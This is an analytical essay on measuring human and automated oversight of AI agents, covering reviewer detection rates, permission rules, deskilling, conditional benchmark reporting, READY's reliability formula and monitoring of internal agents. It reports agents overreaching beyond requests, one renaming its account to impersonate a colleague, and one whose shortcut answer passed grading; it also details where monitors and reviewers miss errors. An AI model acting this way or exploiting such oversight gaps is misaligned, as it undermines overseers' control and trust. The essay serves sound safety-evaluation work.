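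The largest uncertainty is whether an individual reviewer's detection rate falls as they review more, since the 17% and the 5% come from different testers. If each reviewer caught a steady 13.6%, reviewing everything would catch an average of 0.68 of the five dangerous actions and reviewing the riskiest 20 would catch 0.54, so fewer prompts would only reduce protection.

In one experiment, fewer prompts came with less protection. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved or refused each action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group relied on automated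 review.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The published counts imply that they blocked about 40%, while people who answered every prompt blocked about 60%. Most had chosen "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

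Overreach also made up a larger share of the remaining prompts, because the rules had removed several harmless ones. If fatigue and rarity were the main causes of misses, people should have caught more of it. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. For instance, people who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's result shows that reducing prompts can fail to make people more careful, but it doesn't refute Turan's model.

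### Disagreement about what counts as a miss

Turan's kappa of 0.52 for agreement about which actions are risky came from three reviewers simulated by a language model, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, was 0.71). The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47).

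The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Someone who objected to exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic reviewer considered unsafe would catch all the unsafe actions by that reviewer's standard, but at most 48% of the 80 that the cautious reviewer considered unsafe. An evaluator who saw the lower figure might blame fatigue, even though the person had a consistent and defensible view of risk.

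Turan gave the simulated reviewers different attitudes to risk, so the figure of 0.52 is not an estimate of how much people disagree. Agreement can be much higher on factual questions. Three people who labelled software tools for Yan had agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.89 on what the tools did and what they affected. An evaluator could reduce the ambiguity by defining a miss factually, for example as approving a payment the user had not requested.

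### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Turan's reviewer tires within a session, and FALCON's recovers overnight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of agents does more lasting damage, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work get less practice at it and lose track of its details, so they become less able to recognise an agent's mistakes. As agents improve, people get even less practice, and the remaining mistakes are the unusual ones that require the most skill to catch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

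The evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of deskilling among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The study is closely relevant because it concerns experts doing their usual work, but without random assignment, other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain a decline. They also cite a study that recorded decreased brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. A decrease during assisted work doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability, and the task was writing rather than finding errors.

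Other support comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post. Some of these writers describe supervising AI as tedious, which suggests a lapse in attention that a break might fix rather than a loss of skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a broader criticism that applies here too: nearly all the oversight evidence it draws on predates agents that work for long periods, and researchers have rarely tested whether the findings carry over.

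The experiment on silent code defects by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the argument little support, since previous use of AI agents made no detectable difference to the results. With only 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill. But participants improved after feedback, which suggests that checking an agent's work can also build skill if people find out about their mistakes.

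A stronger test would randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for several months, then have both groups rest before reviewing work with the same planted errors. The rest would remove most short-term fatigue, so a lower d′ among the agent users would suggest they had lost skill. Company records alone couldn't show this, because if reviewers object less often each month, they may be losing their judgement or the agent may be making fewer mistakes.

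If Mitchell and colleagues are right, tests with newly recruited reviewers will overestimate how many errors long-term users catch. The overestimate would probably be largest for the most capable agents, because they leave their users the least work to practise on.

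## Should benchmarks report results conditional on detection?

A benchmark that reports only a failure rate leaves readers to guess how many errors an overseer stopped. Evaluators could instead publish each result with the detection rate that produced it, or show what the result would be at several detection rates. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm an agent does in use depends on how often it makes errors and how many of them the overseer catches.
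2. Detection rates vary widely between overseers, kinds of error and working conditions.
3. A test with one overseer, whose detection rate nobody states, shows a single point on a curve.
4. Evaluators can measure the detection rate, or at least put limits on it.
5. Evaluators should therefore report safety results conditional on the detection rate.

A benchmark could report the same escaped-error rate of 1% for two different agents. One makes errors in 1% of its actions, and its overseer catches none of them. The other makes errors in 10% of its actions, and its overseer catches nine out of ten. If a company then relies on people who catch 14% of errors, about the rate for Anthropic's testers, the first agent's errors would take effect in 0.9% of actions and the second's in 8.6%.

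The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that readers will run the agent with a different overseer from the one in the test. Almost everyone who reads a public leaderboard will, but a company that tests an agent with the same staff who will supervise it can use the combined failure rate as it stands.

Some differences in detection matter much more than others. In Anthropic's study, people's detection rate fell during a session, but this raised escaped errors by only about 14%. Raising detection from their early rate of 17% to the automated check's 89% would reduce escaped errors by 87%. For agents like these, the most useful thing to know about a test is probably whether an effective automated check was running.

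A formula can also contain a hidden assumption about the overseer. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a way for companies to estimate from past records how reliably an agent could handle a process such as purchasing. A rule passes uncertain or high-value steps to a person, and the paper's measure of safe completion counts all of those steps as correct. Suppose a purchase takes six steps, two go to a person, and the agent gets each of the other four right 95% of the time. The measure gives 0.95⁴, or 81%. If the person gets each step right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 66%.

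### How READY reports reliability

The closest existing practice is READY, the method in *READY or Not*, which the data and evaluation company Scale AI published in September 2026. It estimates how much human review an agent's work needs to reach a chosen reliability. Scale AI tried it on medical auditing. Agents read hospital records and answered questions such as whether a patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then stated their confidence as a percentage. Under the policy that Scale AI tested, a company would accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the agent and the reviewer together is

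R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

R is the share of all cases that end correctly, c is the share accepted without review, and a is the share of accepted cases that the agent got right. Review success, a_h, is the probability that a case sent to a reviewer ends correctly.

Scale AI tested 16 systems on 750 cases, using half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check the result. No clinicians took part in the review stage, so Scale AI assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 5, the policy accepted 70.4% of the test cases, and about 84% of those were right. The policy's reliability was therefore 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%.

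To qualify at a target of 76%, a system needed a lower 95% confidence bound of at least 76%, which made it unlikely to qualify because of a lucky sample. Sonnet 5's bound was 83%. The break-even value is the lowest review success rate at which the bound still reaches the target. Sonnet 5's accepted cases contribute 56 percentage points to its bound, so its reviewed cases must contribute the other 20. Reviewed cases make up 29.6% of the total, so about 68% of them must end correctly.

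Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the pair from the previous section, were almost equally accurate when working alone (72.5% and 72.8%), so an accuracy leaderboard would show them as tied. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review more cases (39.2%) and had a higher break-even value (about 80%), because its confidence ratings were worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital whose clinicians resolve 75% of reviewed cases correctly could meet the target with Sonnet 5 at these thresholds but not with GPT-5.4.

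Sometimes even a perfect reviewer would not be enough for a model to qualify. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%. A perfect reviewer would have raised that bound only to about 74%, because the model sent just 10.9% of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, so its reliability of 90% is just the rate the researchers assumed for the reviewer.

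In an appendix, Scale AI repeated the analysis with other values of review success, for 31 reliability targets and all 16 systems.

| Assumed review success | Average share of cases sent to review | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | At least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | At least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | At least 85% |

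With an assumed review success of 80%, any system that handles some cases alone reaches at most 77.5% reliability. The agents and their answers are the same in every row. Scale AI acknowledges that review success may vary with the threshold, since a stricter selection can leave reviewers with harder cases, but it holds review success constant within each row.

### Why review success is not detection

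A reviewed case can end correctly without the reviewer noticing anything, because the agent may have been right already. Let q be the share of reviewed cases that the agent got wrong, d the detection rate, and r the chance that a reviewer who notices an error fixes it. If reviewers never spoil a right answer, review success is

a_h = (1 − q) + q·d·r

If the agent is wrong in 40% of the reviewed cases, a reviewer who approves everything has a detection rate of zero and a review success of 60%. A reviewer who notices half the errors and fixes 90% of those has a review success of 78%. If that reviewer also raises false alarms on 10% of the correct answers and replaces half of those answers with wrong ones, review success falls to 75%.

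The same reasoning narrows the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. If each was as accurate on the test cases as on the cases used to choose its threshold, Sonnet 5 was already right in about 46% of the cases sent to review and GPT-5.4 in about 64%. Reviewers would then have to correct about 40% of Sonnet 5's errors to reach its break-even value of 68%, and about 45% of GPT-5.4's to reach 80%. These correction rates are much closer together than the break-even values because more of GPT-5.4's reviewed answers were already right. The rates are rough estimates, and Sonnet 5's would drop from 40% to 32% if it had been two points more accurate on the test cases.

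Fixing an error can be harder than noticing it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An overseer who noticed this late could restart the agent from an earlier point, but the account would still have the wrong name.

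Evaluators who measure review success directly can use that measurement in READY's formula without knowing d or r. They need d and r separately to predict results with another agent, since q would change, or to decide whether reviewers need better displays or better tools for undoing damage.

### Human checkers in nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear engineers have estimated the reliability of human operators and checkers for decades. Kelly and Boring (2009) describe the usual procedure in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts identify the mistakes people could make, place them in a model of how an accident might unfold, and estimate the probability of each mistake.

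The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and colleagues published its final version in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Analysts using THERP assign a failure probability to a person who checks someone else's work, instead of assuming that the check works.

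One exercise in the course concerns a leak of reactor coolant outside the containment building. A supervisor reads out the emergency procedure and an operator carries out the steps. The model treats the two as moderately dependent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely. Students have to work out which chances to recover from a mistake the model includes, and why it leaves out one that seems feasible.

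With SPAR-H, a later and simpler method, analysts state a person's reliability together with the conditions it depends on. The worksheet in the course starts with a 1% chance that an operator will fail to diagnose a problem, then multiplies it by a factor for each working condition. Barely adequate time multiplies the chance by 10 and high stress by 2, so a rushed operator under high stress has a 20% chance of failing. With extra time and otherwise normal conditions, the chance is 0.1%. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which condition to dispute.

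These probabilities describe operators diagnosing faults in a power plant, so they should not be applied to people who approve an agent's commands. Stating the checker's failure probability and the conditions behind it is still a useful precedent for benchmarks. NRC's *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* also covers how to adjust for dependence when a second person checks the work.

A radiotherapy accident in the course materials shows why dependence matters. In November 1991, a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a treatment machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then both checked the machine's printout against that same chart, so the second person's check could not reveal the mistake. An observer happened to ask how long the treatment would take, and the doctor said about a minute and a half while the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The discrepancy led them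 to the mistake, but the patient had already received some radiation in the wrong place.

An assigned probability can also describe a check that rarely happens as intended. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses who had to double-check certain medicines. The nurses complied with the rule more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were truly independent in only 1% of administrations. Mandatory double-checking had no significant association with medication errors. An analyst who relied on the written rule would have assumed a safeguard that was almost always missing, and readers of a benchmark that states only "with human approval" could make the same mistake.

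### Would a score for the agent alone be enough?

One objection to conditional reporting is that a benchmark should measure only the agent, because developers can improve their agents but have little control over how carefully a customer reads prompts. If evaluators publish the error rate, p, anyone can multiply it by one minus their own detection rate to get the rate of errors they would miss.

This objection is right in simple cases. If an agent makes one kind of error, and an overseer's objection always stops it for good, the full curve is a straight line from p at zero detection to zero at perfect detection, so publishing the curve adds no information beyond p.

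But many benchmarks don't publish p. A score on τ-bench already includes the simulated customer's corrections, and nobody can calculate the error rate from it without knowing how many errors the customer stopped. An agent that asks for approval also can't continue without an answer, so evaluators who want to test it alone have to choose a rule for answering, such as approving every request.

Graders can also miss errors that don't show in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on fruit fly data. The agent had to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly for the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close enough to the true average for the answer to pass. The team found the error only when they reviewed how the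 agent had reached its answer.

Even an accurate value of p doesn't show how an agent responds to objections. An agent that tries again after a refusal will do more harm than one that stops, even if their error rates are equal. Evaluators therefore need at least one test with an overseer who objects. If agents reliably accept a refusal, the agent-only score is still the simplest and best result to publish.

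Another objection is that the overseer's effect on the failure rate rarely matters. As an earlier section showed, the ranking of agents stays the same if the overseer detects the same share of every agent's errors, so someone who only wants the safest agent can ignore the detection rate. The usual reply is that different agents make different kinds of error, and overseers catch some kinds more often than others. A buyer may also need to know whether the safest agent is safe enough to use, which a ranking can't show.

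That reply is weaker when people are the only overseers and catch very few errors, because two agents can then switch ranks only if their error rates are already close. Differences that small are often within a benchmark's margin of error. Conditional reporting matters more for agents that run with strong automated checks, because the errors that escape can depend almost entirely on which kinds the checks miss.

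Leaderboards also need one number to sort by, which a table of conditional results doesn't provide. A benchmark could sort by the result with no overseer and show the others beside it, much as a car's fuel economy label can show separate figures for city and motorway driving. Replacing the failure rate with a single conditional number, such as the share of cases that need review, could make the reporting worse.

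In READY, for example, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, at 66.4%, and Qwen's confidence ratings were better at identifying its errors. Yet at the 76% reliability target, Qwen needed people to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Scale AI attributes this to the limited set of thresholds that Qwen's confidence ratings allowed. The nearest usable threshold produced a reliability of 87%, so Qwen used far more review than the target required. *READY or Not* therefore recommends comparing systems across the whole range of targets. But people will still quote whichever column of results comes first, so publishing several columns only partly solves the problem.

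### Unknown rates, flattering rates and blame

The premise that evaluators can measure detection is the most open to challenge. Nobody knows how many errors people miss in ordinary use, because most missed errors are never discovered. Testers can plant errors, but this makes errors more common, and people tend to catch a larger share when errors are common.

If planting errors raises detection, an escaped-error rate calculated from the test will be too low. The rate with no overseer will be too high, unless the overseer's needless objections cause new errors, so the true rate should lie between the two. For example, if an agent makes errors in 3% of its actions and people catch 60% of planted errors, between 1.2% and 3% of its actions should end in an escaped error. The agent should then meet a company's limit of 4% and exceed a limit of 1%, but testers couldn't tell whether it meets a limit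 of 2%. The range isn't guaranteed, because it assumes that planted errors are no harder to catch than real ones.

Some developers already measure detection with planted cases. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how companies monitor the agents they use internally. After an agent has acted, a language model reads the record and flags suspicious behaviour. Further filters may discard some flags, and people review the rest. To test this process, OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are records containing the kind of harmful action they worry about.

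Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags these attacks, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends publishing the share that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. These figures matter because losses at each stage multiply. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see, the developer acts on only about 50% of attacks but could truthfully publish the 90% figure.

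Developers could also choose a flattering detection rate. An assumed rate of 95% makes any agent look 20 times as safe as it is without oversight. A benchmark can prevent this by fixing the detection rates in advance or by having an independent group measure them. Break-even values also offer some protection, since readers can compare them with evidence about real reviewers. GPT-5.6 Luna qualified at READY's assumed review success rate of 90%, but its break-even value was 89%, a margin of only one percentage point.

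These protections don't stop a developer from choosing easy errors. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags 100% of the records that employees independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. In READY, the assumed review success also affects the break-even value, because it helps determine how many cases go to a reviewer. An independent benchmark would have to specify the errors and the review policy as well as the detection rate.

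The most serious objection to conditional results is that developers could use them to blame overseers for every accident. For example, a developer could point to a statement that its agent is safe if the overseer catches 80% of errors. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. They argue that developers tend to give users pause buttons and approval prompts, but not the knowledge or visibility users need to use them well.

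In one case Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person could in principle have caught any error by reading them all. If a benchmark published the detection rate that person must reach, it would make an unrealistic demand look like a reasonable condition of use.

Conditional reporting can also protect users. If an agent needs an overseer who catches 80% of errors, and tests show that typical users catch 14%, the published figures are evidence that the developer released a product whose safety condition most customers couldn't meet. A single failure rate from a test with an expert overseer would not have shown this. The protection depends on publishing the measured rate beside the required one, along with what the overseers could see, how long they had and whether they could stop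 the agent.

But benchmark designers can't control how companies use their figures. An employer could write the break-even value into a job description without giving reviewers extra time. Passi and Singh want developers to make agents' work easier to trace. They also want organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt a process. Conditional reporting can show that these measures are missing, but someone other than the benchmark's designers has to require them.

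### Three formats for one agent

To compare ways of reporting results, suppose a coding agent takes 1,000 actions. It attempts 20 plainly destructive commands and 10 harmful commands that look routine, such as running a script that deletes files. The other 970 actions are acceptable. A company will tolerate at most 10 errors that the overseer misses per 1,000 actions.

A full curve shows the result at every level of caution. The table gives four points on that curve, calculated using signal detection theory and assuming the overseer's sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 for plain errors and 1 for disguised ones.

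| False-alarm rate | Needless objections | Plain errors caught | Disguised errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 57% | 9% | 18 |
| 5% | 49 | 80% | 26% | 11 |
| 20% | 194 | 95% | 56% | 5 |

This overseer meets the limit only with a false-alarm rate of about 7%, or 68 needless objections per 1,000 actions. The curve lets each company choose a balance between interruptions and harm. It also shows that as the overseer becomes more cautious, it stops most plain errors long before it stops most disguised ones. But the evaluator has to know how sensitive the overseer is to each kind of error, and most points on the curve would come from a model, not from a test. Real results could be quite different if the overseer's judgements don't follow the theory.

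A break-even value is much shorter to report. If an agent makes 30 errors and the limit is 10 uncaught errors, the overseer has to catch at least 67%. Evaluators can calculate this without testing any overseer, and a company can compare it with what it knows about its own staff.

The break-even value is easy to misuse when some errors are harder to catch than others. If the company plants only plain errors and its reviewers catch 70% of them, the reviewers appear to pass. But if they catch none of the disguised errors, 16 errors escape in total. Setting a separate limit for each kind of error would avoid this. If the company allows 5 escaped errors of each kind, its reviewers must catch 75% of the plain errors and 50% of the disguised ones. The requirement should also include a maximum false-alarm rate, since an overseer who rejects everything would meet any break-even value. With a maximum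 of 5%, the overseer in the table would pass on plain errors by catching 80% of them, but fail on disguised errors by catching only 26%.

The remaining format reports results at a few anchors, which are specific overseers that readers can recognise. In this invented example, the evaluators tested the agent with no overseer, with a group of people and with an automated check.

| Overseer | Plain errors caught | Disguised errors caught | False-alarm rate | Needless objections | Errors that escape |
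|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every request approved) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30 |
| People, measured | 15% | 10% | 1% | 10 | 26 |
| Automated check, measured | 90% | 60% | 0.5% | 5 | 6 |

Only the automated check meets the limit. The row with no overseer gives a score for the agent alone, which a leaderboard can sort by. The other rows come from tests, so they include effects that a formula would leave out, such as an agent retrying after a refusal or wearing out its reviewers with constant requests.

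Anchors cost more than the other formats. To measure a detection rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 200 planted errors of each kind. Testing two kinds would take about 400 sessions if each person saw only one error, to keep errors rare. Testers would ideally repeat this for every agent, because the agent affects how closely people watch it. An automated check is far cheaper to test, since evaluators can rerun it on saved actions. A simulated overseer would also be cheap, but evaluators would first have to show that it catches errors at a realistic rate.

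The anchors are probably the best main format for a public benchmark, with a break-even value for each kind of error beside them. Evaluators who can't test people with every agent could publish the other two rows and the break-even values, and leave the row for people blank until someone has measured it. The full curve is more useful for research on a particular overseer, where there is enough data to check its shape.
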